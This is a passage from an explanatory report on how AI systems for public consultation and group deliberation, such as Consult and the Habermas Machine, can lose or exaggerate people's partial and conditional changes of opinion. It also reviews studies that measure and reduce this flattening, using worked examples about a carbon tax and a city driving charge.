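Officials who use Consult can correct it before and after it assigns topics. Editing the list of topics gives them the best chance to preserve the conditions people attach to their support. If they notice that many people support the tax only with rebates, they can ask for a topic called "support only with rebates". But in the Scottish consultation, an engineer used Consult to keep the topics neutral whenever reviewers asked for changes, so that topic might have turned back into "rebates". Staff also found the editing demanding and slow.

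Checking individual responses is less useful for this purpose, because reviewers make corrections by ticking topics. A reviewer who noticed the woman's "only if" could not record it unless the list already contained a suitable topic. The checks are also quick, with a median of 23 seconds per response in Scotland and 19 seconds in the Work and Pensions consultation, although many responses are short.

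People may also do fewer of these checks in future. The Scottish reviewers told Makinson and colleagues they would prefer not to check every response, but wanted some human review to continue. The Department for Transport recommends making formal checks of assigned topics optional and having staff focus on reviewing the list and interpreting the results.

In a small study within the US audit, one annotator labelled 40 comments, saw the models' labels and could then revise the originals. The annotator changed 21 labels. Twelve of the changes matched an idea that a model had already suggested, and nine introduced an idea that no model had suggested. This suggests that a reviewer who sees a model's answer first may follow it in some cases and improve on it in others.

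Access to the original responses is a stronger safeguard, but only if officials use it. Consult's dashboard lets officials open the responses behind each topic, and Transport staff read responses to choose quotations for their reports. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that any automated synthesis of public input should be traceable to what people said, and that those people should be able to contest it. After a call for evidence on digital inclusion received 800 responses, the Incubator for AI found that staff still had to read all of them to write the full report. Reading every response protects the conditions people attach to their views well, but it would take far longer with 100,000 responses.

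Manual analysis, which officials used before these tools, has similar weaknesses. Analysts usually read some of the responses, draw up a list of topics and count how often each one appears, so conditions can disappear from their tables too. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends basing the list on 100 to 200 responses. If 1% of people set a particular condition, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including none of them, and a sample of 200 has about a 13% chance. In large consultations, analysts sometimes sort only a sample of the responses, whereas both tools process every one. People also make clerical mistakes. In DSIT's early test, the two advisers skipped part of a response, put a label in the wrong place or misapplied the method in 29 of 1,200 cases.

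An analyst who reads "only if households got the money back" can mention it in the report even if no topic on the list covers it. When a model sorts the responses, an official may never see that condition unless it turns up in a sample or someone opens the responses about rebates.

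## What happens when a model writes a group's summary or common statement?

Consultation tools such as Consult sort responses by topic and leave officials to draw the conclusions. In other systems, a language model writes the conclusions, either as a summary of a group's views or as a statement for the whole group to endorse. One short text then represents everyone, and a small error about a few people can change how it describes the majority.

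Suppose 100 people discuss a plan to charge drivers for entering the city centre. At first, 60 support the charge and 40 oppose it. After the discussion, 15 of the supporters want it only if low earners are exempt, and nobody else has changed their mind.

| Label for the 15 | For | Neutral | Against | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 45 | 0 | 55 | Overstated change, as 15 stance flips |
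| Neutral | 45 | 15 | 40 | False neutral |
| Supporters | 60 | 0 | 40 | Missed change |
| Supporters on a condition | 60, of whom 15 want the exemption | 0 | 40 | None |

The first row turns a 60–40 majority into a 45–55 minority, although nobody has come to oppose the charge in every form. The third row keeps the majority but omits the exemption it depends on. If the council read only "60% support the charge" and introduced the charge without the exemption, 55 of the 100 people would oppose the result. Each total can be correct for a different charge, since 60 people would accept one with the exemption (if the other 45 supporters don't mind it) and 45 would accept one without it. A summary therefore has to specify which charge it means.

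### Summaries of hundreds of opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing how well models summarise large numbers of opinions. For each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, 300 Americans wrote their opinions. Five models summarised sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and judged one of the summaries.

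The judges rated how informative and neutral the summary was, whether they would approve of policymakers using it, and how much it reflected their own perspective. The last rating, called representativeness, is the most relevant here, but it measures whether a summary captures an opinion, not whether it preserves the opinion's strength. One of the 15 conditional supporters might read, "Most participants support the charge, while others worry about low earners." She could reasonably give the summary 4 out of 5 because it mentions both her support and her worry. But the sentence attributes the worry to other people and omits that her support depends on the exemption.

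The judges had not contributed to the summaries they read, so someone with an unusual view might give a low rating just because none of the original writers shared it. To score summaries against the opinions they were based on, the researchers needed an automatic judge. General-purpose models were poor at this, as their ratings never correlated above 0.4 with people's on any of the four questions. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on the human ratings. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, which is better but still moderate.

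DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models. The models' average scores across the four measures ranged from 0.55 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, then levelled off. In a test of two of the models, the order of the opinions made no consistent difference, unlike in the parliamentary debates, where models often left out speakers from the middle.

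The summaries represented minority views less well than other views. For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each. They identified minorities by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and also by using software to find opinions unlike the rest. On a question about tariffs, representation scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who saw themselves as a minority than for others. On a question about how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. For the opinions that the software picked out, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Groups chosen at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance can't explain the pattern. The gaps are modest, though, since a difference of 0.04 corresponds to about a third of a point on the judges' five-point scale.

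The two methods mostly found different people, overlapping by less than 10%. Those who called themselves a minority often held fairly common views but expressed them with uncertainty, for example by writing "I'm not sure". The researchers suggest that models overlook such opinions more easily because the people writing them sound less confident or clear. If so, models would be especially likely to overlook people who had become less sure of a view. But the researchers based this explanation on reading examples, and they did not compare hedged opinions with confident ones on the same side.

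### How the Habermas Machine works

Unlike a summary, which describes a group from outside, a common statement needs the group's agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system from Google DeepMind that writes such statements. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

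Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom discussed three questions in an hour. They never spoke to each other, and everything went through the machine:

1. Each person rates how far they agree with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high."
2. For the first question, each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long and usually with reasons.
3. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
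4. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
5. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats the process to produce several statements.
6. The participants rate and rank these statements, and each writes a critique of the winner.
7. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements. The participants rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.
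8. After discussing all three questions, everyone rates the positions from the first step again.

The fourth step is where the machine could misread a qualified view. Take a group of five discussing the charge for drivers: two people support it, two oppose it, and one supports it only with the exemption. Imagine that there are just three candidate statements:

- A: "We support the charge."
- B: "We support the charge if low earners are exempt."
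- C: "We oppose the charge."

The two supporters would rank them A, B, C, and the two opponents C, B, A. The conditional supporter would rank them B, C, A, because she prefers no charge to one without the exemption. The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, always picks a statement that beats every other in head-to-head comparisons, if there is one. The result depends entirely on what the machine predicts for her:

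| Predicted view of the fifth person | Predicted ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the charge with the exemption | B, C, A | B, by 3–2 against each of the others |
| Supports the charge | A, B, C | A, by 3–2 against each of the others |
| Opposes the charge | C, B, A | C, by 3–2 against each of the others |

If the machine predicts her view correctly, her condition ends up in the group's statement; otherwise, the group seems to hold a different view. As safeguards, the real procedure lets people rank several statements themselves and object to the winner. But they can only rank the statements the machine shows them, and in this example a wrong prediction would have ruled out B before they saw it.

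The rankings also omit how much each person cares. The second model first gives every statement a score for each person. Tessler and colleagues trained it with a standard formula, in which the chance that someone prefers statement A to statement B depends on the two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

A large difference between the scores therefore means a nearly certain preference. The machine then turns the scores into a ranking, which keeps only their order. Someone who would slightly prefer an exemption and someone who would vote against the charge without one could both have B ranked first.

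In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose this design because adding up the strengths of people's preferences assumes that those strengths can be compared between people, and because people could gain influence by exaggerating. They also accept that the machine's predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words, and propose showing the predictions to participants so that participants can correct them.

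### How people's positions moved

Because the participants rated the positions themselves before and after the discussions, the study has a record of their views that doesn't depend on anything the machine wrote. Tessler and colleagues turned these ratings into an index for each group:

group agreement = the difference between the share who agree and the share who disagree

In three sets of groups, the index rose by about 8 percentage points on average. In the first set, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

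The index counts people as agreeing or disagreeing "to any extent", so it treats partial revisions unevenly. Suppose four members of a group agree with a position and the fifth disagrees, which gives an index of 60:

| Change in the fifth member's rating | New index |
|---|---|
| From firm disagreement to slight disagreement | 60 |
| From slight disagreement to neutral | 80 |
| From slight disagreement to slight agreement | 100 |

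The first change may be the largest of the three, but the index doesn't register it. The second is a partial revision and raises the index half as much as a stance flip. An average increase of 8 points could therefore come from a few people changing sides or from more people giving up a weak stance.

In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed the same nine questions. The average rating for reducing the number of people in prison rose by 0.58 points, and the share on the "agree" side rose from 60% to 75%. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

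Tessler and colleagues tested whether reading other opinions was enough to influence people by having another 75 groups read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement. Agreement in those groups stayed the same, which is good evidence that mediation had an effect that reading alone did not. It doesn't show that the machine does better than ordinary discussion, because these participants couldn't reply to one another. They also didn't write critiques, and writing critiques may itself encourage people to reconsider.

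Views may also converge without an AI mediator. In a separate experiment, one member of each group acted as mediator and wrote statements in competition with the AI, for a bonus. Participants preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time, but their views converged by a similar amount when the human mediator's statement won. Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest that the process of mediation may matter more than who writes the statement.

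### What the statement says and what people believe

People can endorse a statement without having changed their minds. At the end of each discussion, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's 30.1% of the time and had not changed 60.3% of the time. But when asked which text best expressed their current view, they chose the group's final statement 66.6% of the time and their own original opinion 33.3% of the time.

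The shares for "no change" and for the group's statement add up to 126.9%, so on at least 26.9% of occasions someone must have reported no change and still preferred the group's statement to their own words. Perhaps the machine had expressed their view better than they had. Tessler and colleagues mention that people might instead endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, even if it doesn't fully match their view.

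Tessler and colleagues (2026) define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. In the example, only one of the five people believes the statement "We support the charge if low earners are exempt." Under this definition, the two opponents could accept it as a basis for further talks and still oppose the charge. The two unconditional supporters could accept it too, though neither had asked for an exemption.

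A reader who took "we" literally would conclude that two opponents had changed sides and two supporters had added a condition. The machine would have preserved one person's qualification by attributing it to everyone. Officials who want to know what people believe should therefore use the individual ratings and opinions, and treat the statement as a record of what the group was willing to accept.

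The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later ratings reflected the initial positions of the others in their group. Tessler and colleagues conclude that a good statement helped people shift their perspective. But people who were already open to the others' views may have moved further and also liked the statement more.

### The treatment of minorities

A system that seeks wide approval could just write what the majority thinks. To test whether the Habermas Machine did this, Tessler and colleagues used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They used these numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree", then calculated how much weight the statements gave each side.

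People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The critiques probably explain the increase, because people in the minority had more reason to object to the first statements.

This is evidence against the idea that the machine ignores dissent, but it concerns only how far a statement leans to one side. "We are divided over the charge" and "We support the charge if low earners are exempt" could fall at a similar point on the line. The method is also imprecise. Where people's opinions fell on the line correlated at 0.64 with how they had rated the position, so the line accounts for about 41% of the variation in their ratings. When outside readers compared the machine's statements with those of the human mediators, they found no significant difference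 in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

People's own positions still moved more often toward the majority than toward the minority. Depending on the set of groups, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Groups that saw more statements leaning toward the majority did not move further in that direction, so exposure to the majority's view alone probably did not cause the shift.

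### Does the machine aim too much at agreement?

Political theorists object to making agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overemphasises agreement, keeps people apart and reduces their role to supplying opinions and rating statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related point that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

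In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether the machine might find a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions in place. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think an AI is neutral. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers adds that the designers built the machine to bring people together and then counted convergence as a success.

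These objections matter for partial revisions because an easy way to win approval is to leave out whatever divides people. All 100 people in the opening example could endorse "We want a city centre that everyone can afford to reach." That statement would score well on agreement but omit the charge, the exemption and the disagreement. In the experiments, outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', which suggests that the machine's statements were not usually this empty. But the groups had only about five members, and Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement in much larger groups could produce short, bland statements.

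They propose working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table and then combine the statements. People could inspect the result at every stage. An uncommon condition might still disappear early on. If 15% of residents wanted the exemption and everyone sat at random tables, more than half of the tables would have at most one person who wanted it.

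The designers' main reply to their critics is that the machine only makes proposals, which people can criticise, revise and reject. They add that a statement can describe a disagreement, in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Such a statement could accurately report that, in the opening example, the group is divided over the charge and some supporters would oppose it without the exemption.

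There is good evidence that criticism and revision help. In the three main sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To rule out a preference for whatever came last, Tessler and colleagues had another 50 groups compare revised statements with ones the machine had written without seeing the critiques. Participants ranked the revised statements higher. A conditional supporter whose condition was missing from the original statement would therefore have had a real chance to restore it.

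The experiments provide less evidence about rejection. Participants could rate a statement low, but the last step asked them to choose between two winning statements, and the voting rule produces a winner no matter how little people like the candidates. But Wichers goes too far in describing the machine as moving past disagreement altogether. After the discussions, more than 60% of the groups in the first set still had members who were neutral or on different sides.

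### Later systems

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could not change an opinion once they had submitted it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that builds on the idea but lets users change their opinions. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views and takes part in discussions for them. The agents write opinions, and propose and rank group statements. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

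Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site then recalculates the winning statement. Someone who came to support the charge only with an exemption could say so months later, but she would have to notice that her agent was still expressing her old view. The site sends her a weekly email about the action that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent her. Since the model checks each action against the agent's notes, it can't detect a change of mind she never mentioned.

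The agents' opinions also resemble each other. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction of meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, and opinions based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. These results suggest that agents lose some of what sets their users apart before anyone tries to combine their views. They don't prove over-convergence, because only 33 opinions came from interviews and people can use similar words for different positions.

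Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using data from ten discussions. No method was best at both representing the agents' opinions and giving policymakers something they could act on. The judges were language models, and such judges agreed only weakly with people in DeliberationBank, which is a reason for caution.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for giving AI a smaller role, in which it helps people reflect, summarise and moderate discussions without making judgements for them. They also warn that summaries often underrepresent minority views. They point to platforms such as Pol.is and deliberation.io, which can show how opinions are distributed so that people see where they agree and disagree. A chart of those opinions could show the 45, 15 and 40 people separately, as long as the platform let them state a condition. Stanford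 researchers tried deliberation.io with the city of Washington, D.C., and planned a second pilot for October 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

AI can also help before the discussion starts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some participants first talked to a chatbot that helped them think through their own views without steering them toward an answer. Their groups then had better discussions than groups that had reflected without help or not at all, by a standard measure of how well people justify their arguments and respect opposing ones. The differences were fairly small (0.27 and 0.31 standard deviations) and clearest in groups that disagreed. The experiment measured the quality of the discussion,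 so it doesn't show whether people stated their conditions more clearly. But a model can preserve a condition only if someone states it, and a person who has worked out beforehand that her support depends on an exemption is more likely to say so.

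## How can flattening be measured and reduced?

To measure flattening, researchers need to know how far a person's view moved and how much movement a model recorded. Few of the studies described so far have both figures for the same person.

### A test with matched texts

A direct test would give a model three versions of a text by one person, identical except for how much the person's view changes. For the carbon tax supporter, every version could begin: "I've backed the carbon tax for years. Then a friend showed me that it takes a larger share of income from poor households." Only the endings would differ:

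| Version | Ending | Her own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | "I've thought about that, and I back the tax as firmly as ever." | 85, then 85 |
| Partial revision | "I've thought about that, and I still back the tax, but less firmly, and only with rebates." | 85, then 60 |
| Full reversal | "I've thought about that, and now I'm against the tax." | 85, then 20 |

The model would produce its usual record, such as a label, a summary or a memory note. If the record had no number, readers who had seen only the record could estimate her two ratings. They could also say whether she had set a condition.

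All three versions contain the same objection, so the test would show whether a model responds to what she concluded or only to her having heard a good argument. If the record showed a loss of support in the first version, the model would have treated hearing the objection as a change of mind.

The main difficulty is that only one version can be true of a real person. Researchers could recruit people who had partly changed their minds and ask them to write the other two versions as if they were true. Participants would have to imagine their ratings for those two, so researchers would need to analyze the true version separately.

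### Signed errors and recorded flips

Suppose that a change counts as positive when it goes towards the objection. Then

signed error = reported change − true change

A positive error means the record overstates the change, and a negative error means it understates the change or misses it. (People who move away from the objection need a separate analysis, because the signs then mean the opposite.) A second measure counts the worst overstatements:

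flip rate = partial revisions recorded as stance flips / all partial revisions

Here are both for three invented supporters of the carbon tax, all of whom partly revised their views:

| Person | True ratings | Recorded ratings | True change | Reported change | Signed error | Recorded as a flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85 to 60 | 85 to 30 | 25 | 55 | +30 | Yes |
| Ben | 90 to 70 | 90 to 90 | 20 | 0 | −20 | No |
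| Chloe | 80 to 65 | 80 to 75 | 15 | 5 | −10 | No |

The average signed error is (30 − 20 − 10) / 3 = 0, even though all three records are wrong. The average absolute error is 20 points, and the flip rate is one in three. A study should therefore report both of these along with the signed average.

None of these figures measures whether a record leaves out a condition. If the record had correctly given Ana's new rating as 60 but left out her demand for rebates, the error for her would have been zero. Researchers would have to count separately how many conditions were kept.

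*Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) already reports both an average signed shift and a rate of stance changes, but it studies stances that a model simulates and uses only three labels. A move from negative to neutral counts the same in that rate as a move from negative to positive.

### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have run the full matched-text test. The closest one with real ratings is *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom rated a statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100. They then discussed a related everyday question with GPT-4o, which had a hidden aim in some conditions, and rated the statement again. Four models predicted each person's second rating from the first rating and the conversation.

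| Model | Average signed error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.27 | 14.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +2.14 | 15.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +2.80 | 16.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.13 | 15.64 |

DeepSeek's overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, but its typical prediction was still off by about 16 points. People's ratings moved by about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have been about as accurate. The predictions were still somewhat informative, as their correlation with the real changes was between 0.38 and 0.46.

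Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4o as underestimating how much people change. But they calculate change as the second rating minus the first, regardless of which way the chatbot was trying to move people. A negative average error therefore shows that the predicted ratings were too low, which means the model underestimated change only if people's ratings mostly rose. The models also had to predict ratings that participants had not necessarily expressed in the conversation, which is harder than recording a stated view.

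*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses matched stories about invented characters. In one, Noor believes her cappuccino contains oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam would give her good reason to change her mind, but merely seeing a carton of almond milk nearby would not. Across 138 sets of stories that differed only in the clue, models judged both the strong clue and the weak but relevant one correctly just 26.7% of the time. Most of their errors came from treating the weak clue as sufficient reason for a change of mind.

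When asked what the character believed after a weak clue, models chose the new belief in 49.4% of answers and "unsure" in 25.9%. The benchmark counts both as errors. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a character whose belief has not changed may still have become less confident, and none of the benchmark's answers describes that. Some of the "unsure" answers could be imprecise descriptions of a partial revision.

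A third study, *Stance Drift* (2026), examines how often a person's stance survives when a model helps to write their message. It covers 112 propositions and five starting stances. A proposition passes if the model succeeds in more than 95% of attempts. For GPT-5.4, the number that passed depended almost entirely on how strong the stance was:

| Starting stance | Propositions that passed, out of 112 |
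|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 109 |
| Agree | 1 |
| Neutral | 45 |
| Disagree | 0 |
| Disagree strongly | 107 |

The pass mark is strict, so a model that kept a moderate stance nine times out of ten would still fail. The pass rates also don't show whether the moderate stances became stronger or weaker. Even so, a developer who tested GPT-5.4 only on strong opinions would have concluded that it was very reliable. Not every model showed this pattern. Llama 4 Maverick passed on 26% to 44% of propositions for every starting stance.

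### Merging beliefs before writing a summary

One way to reduce flattening in summaries of many opinions is to take the decision about what the group thinks away from the model that writes the text. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested this on film reviews. Their system works in three steps:

1. A language model turns each review into a belief set, which gives the critic's verdict on up to seven aspects of the film, such as plot and pacing.
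2. A formula finds the combination of verdicts that disagrees least with all the critics together.
3. A language model puts that combination into words and writes a summary.

The second step comes from belief merging, a branch of logic related to the theories of belief revision described earlier. It considers every possible combination of verdicts and adds up its distance from each person's belief set. Suppose Ana thinks the carbon tax is effective but unfair, Ben thinks it is effective and fair, and Chloe thinks it is neither. Each verdict on which a person differs from the proposed group view adds 1 to the distance:

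| Possible group view | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective and fair | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Effective but unfair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ineffective but fair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The system would choose "effective but unfair", and the model would write a sentence such as "The tax works, but it is unfair." Ben's belief that the tax is fair and Chloe's doubt that it works would both be lost before the model began to write.

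With this distance measure, belief merging gives the same result as majority voting, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative. If each verdict is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the merged verdict on an aspect is 1 when the average is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below, and only an exact tie produces a value in between.

They tested the system on 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each, and compared it with giving a model all the reviews and asking it to combine them. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 on several criteria. One was whether a summary made disagreements between critics clear:

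| Model writing the summary | Reviews combined by the model | Beliefs merged first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |

Merging greatly improved the Llama models' scores, partly because they sometimes failed at the original task. For one film, both wrote programming instructions instead of a summary. The Qwen models scored about the same either way, and GPT-5 did worse with merging. Aghaebe and colleagues correctly conclude that merging makes results more consistent across models, but the results in the table don't support using it with a strong model.

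The high scores are surprising because the method discards minority verdicts. The summaries in the published examples contrast good acting with a weak plot, but none mentions that critics disagreed about either. GPT-4.1 may have given credit for contrast between aspects of the film instead of disagreement between critics.

The belief sets can represent partial revisions because a critic's verdict can be any number from 0 to 1. But the merging step removes these degrees. If every supporter of the carbon tax fell from 0.85 to 0.60, the merged verdict would be 1 before and after, so the change would be missed. Passing the averages and the spread of scores to the writing model would fix this.

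Conditions are harder to represent. The film version cannot express "only with rebates", and adding "rebates" as another aspect would lose the "only", as can happen with a topic label in Consult. Belief merging in general can handle logical sentences, including "if there is a tax, there are rebates". A system for public consultations could use such sentences, provided a model first extracted the conditions correctly.

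### The Belief Engine

For simulated people, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, propose a similar separation. A language model still writes what the simulated person says, but a formula decides how much the person's stance changes. The system extracts the claims in each message, notes which side each one supports, scores its strength from 0 to 1 and sets aside near-duplicates. It then calculates

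L = sum of p × ln(1 + s × g)

S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

In the first line, p is +1 for a claim in favour and −1 for a claim against, and s is the claim's strength. The value of g is the anchoring setting, a, for the arguments a person starts with, and the evidence uptake setting, u, for later ones. The sum L is in log-odds, a scale on which each new argument adds or subtracts an amount. The second line converts L to a stance S between −1 (completely against) and +1 (completely in favour), which the writing model receives as an instruction.

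If researchers know a real person's starting position, they can use its log-odds, multiplied by a, in place of the starting arguments. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The carbon tax supporter's rating of 85 corresponds to odds of 85 to 15, or 5.67. Suppose a is 1, so that her starting view has its full weight, and u is also 1. An objection with a strength of 0.8 divides her odds by 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8:

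5.67 / 1.8 = 3.15, and 3.15 / (1 + 3.15) = 0.76

Her rating falls from 85 to 76, a partial revision. With an uptake of only 0.2, the same objection would take her to 83.

The formula has some odd consequences. At these settings, even an argument of maximum strength only halves the odds, which would leave her at 74. Bringing her down to 60 would take at least two arguments, although her friend needed only one. Lower anchoring also weakens a person's view before anyone has argued with it. If a were 0.5, she would start at 70 instead of 85.

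Yang and colleagues checked the formula against 2,495 records of real people from the DEBATE discussions. They started from each person's first private rating, added the arguments that person had received, and compared the result with the final rating. The table gives the typical error on the scale from −1 to +1, measured as the root mean square, which gives large errors more weight.

| Group | People | Assuming no change | Belief Engine |
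|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.466 |
| Moved with the arguments they received | 542 | 0.718 | 0.395 |
| Moved against those arguments | 400 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

Across all participants, the improvement over assuming no change is small. The improvement is large for people who followed the arguments, but it required settings chosen for that group, and nobody can tell who belongs to it until the final ratings are in. One pair of settings can't fit everyone because more than half of the participants didn't change their ratings at all.

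The Belief Engine doesn't automatically prevent over-convergence. In debates between two simulated people who started 1.5 points apart, the final gap averaged 0.53 with the Belief Engine and 1.12 when the prompt just asked the model to reconsider its stance after each message. Researchers can lower the uptake to keep the two sides further apart, but they need human data to know how large the gap should be.

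Its main advantage is that it leaves a record. If the supporter's twin ended up opposing the tax, a researcher could see which claims had changed its position, how strong the system had rated them and whether the system had put any on the wrong side. Fine-tuning a model on human discussions also reduced over-convergence in DEBATE, but it leaves no such record.

The stance is still a single number. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't represent partial agreement on sub-issues, and that two agents can have the same stance for different reasons. They suggest scoring each sub-issue separately, but don't settle how to combine the scores into an overall position. Separate scores would help represent the supporter's concession about poor households, though her demand for rebates would still need a separate note.

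### Asking people to rate and correct

An easier option is to ask people where they stand. Answering with a slider takes a few seconds, and nobody has to infer the strength of a view from its wording. But the question has to allow for degrees. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44% of participants said talking to a language model had "changed their views" on US political issues. That answer could mean anything from a slight doubt to a complete reversal, although the study also measured attitudes before and after.

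Measurements of belief change also depend on when they are taken. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate a belief from 0 to 100 after every message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people whose ratings they grouped by pattern, 44 barely moved. The other 40 moved a lot early on and then partly returned towards their original view. A rating taken halfway through would have exaggerated how much those 40 changed. Similarly, a model that summarised only the first half of the conversation could describe their views at that point accurately but be wrong about their final views.

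Ratings also require asking the same person twice, which officials running a consultation can rarely do. To capture the conditions under which someone would change their mind, the slider needs a follow-up question such as "Is there anything that would make you change sides?"

Another option is to show people the model's account of their view and let them correct it. The carbon tax supporter might see "Supports the tax, 60 out of 100, no conditions" and add rebates as a condition. The best evidence that this works comes from tests of the Habermas Machine, in which participants preferred group statements that the machine had revised using their critiques. There is much less evidence about letting people correct records of their individual views.

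Corrections can also measure the error defined above, which is the difference between the model's rating and the person's own. For that purpose, people should give their own rating before they see the model's. Otherwise they may stay close to it, as the reviewers of Consult may have done.

The main drawback is that it takes people's time. Many won't reply, and those who do may care more about the subject than those who don't. Some will approve an account that sounds reasonable without noticing that a condition is missing. Gaps would be easier to spot in separate fields for side, strength and conditions than in a fluent paragraph.

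### Keeping people's own words

If a summary links to the original quotations, readers can check it without contacting anyone. In the study of health service interviews, for example, a reader could have caught the model's overly general interpretations this way. The Belief Engine's stored claims are less useful for such checks because the system rewords them.

Links are easy to provide but only help if readers follow them. A quotation can leave out a condition that the person stated elsewhere. In a sensitive consultation, publishing people's exact words might also identify them.

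A more radical option is to skip the summary and present a few of the original opinions, but choosing the most popular ones can leave out a large minority. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several selection rules, including some based on a principle called justified representation.

Suppose n people each approve some of the opinions, and only k opinions can be shown. A selection satisfies justified representation if every group of at least n/k people who all approve the same opinion includes at least one person who approves a selected opinion.

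In the previous section's example, 15 of the 100 people who discussed charging drivers support the charge only if low earners are exempt. If the council shows five opinions, a group needs 100/5 = 20 members to have a guarantee, so the 15 have none. If it shows seven, the threshold falls to about 14.3, so the guarantee covers them. But the guarantee is weak, because if just one of the 15 also approved "The centre needs cleaner air", selecting that opinion would satisfy the rule for the whole group, and the exemption might never appear.

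A stricter version, balanced justified representation, divides people as evenly as possible among the selected opinions, so that one or two popular opinions can't represent nearly everyone. Hafid and colleagues add a preference for opinions that differ from one another.

They tested the rules on discussions among Americans about the right to protest. On the two most divisive questions, when only two or three opinions could be chosen, their rule usually left the fewest people without one they approved of. Choosing the opinions with the most approvals did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. The general pattern also held in data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom. The program only approximates the formal rule, because checking it exactly would take too long with many participants.

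Original opinions preserve a writer's conditions and doubts word for word, but the method also needs votes on those opinions. In the American discussions, each person voted on only a few opinions, so a model estimated how likely they were to approve the others. Hafid and colleagues then counted any probability above 50% as approval. Someone who would barely accept the charge without an exemption therefore counted the same as someone who fully supported it.
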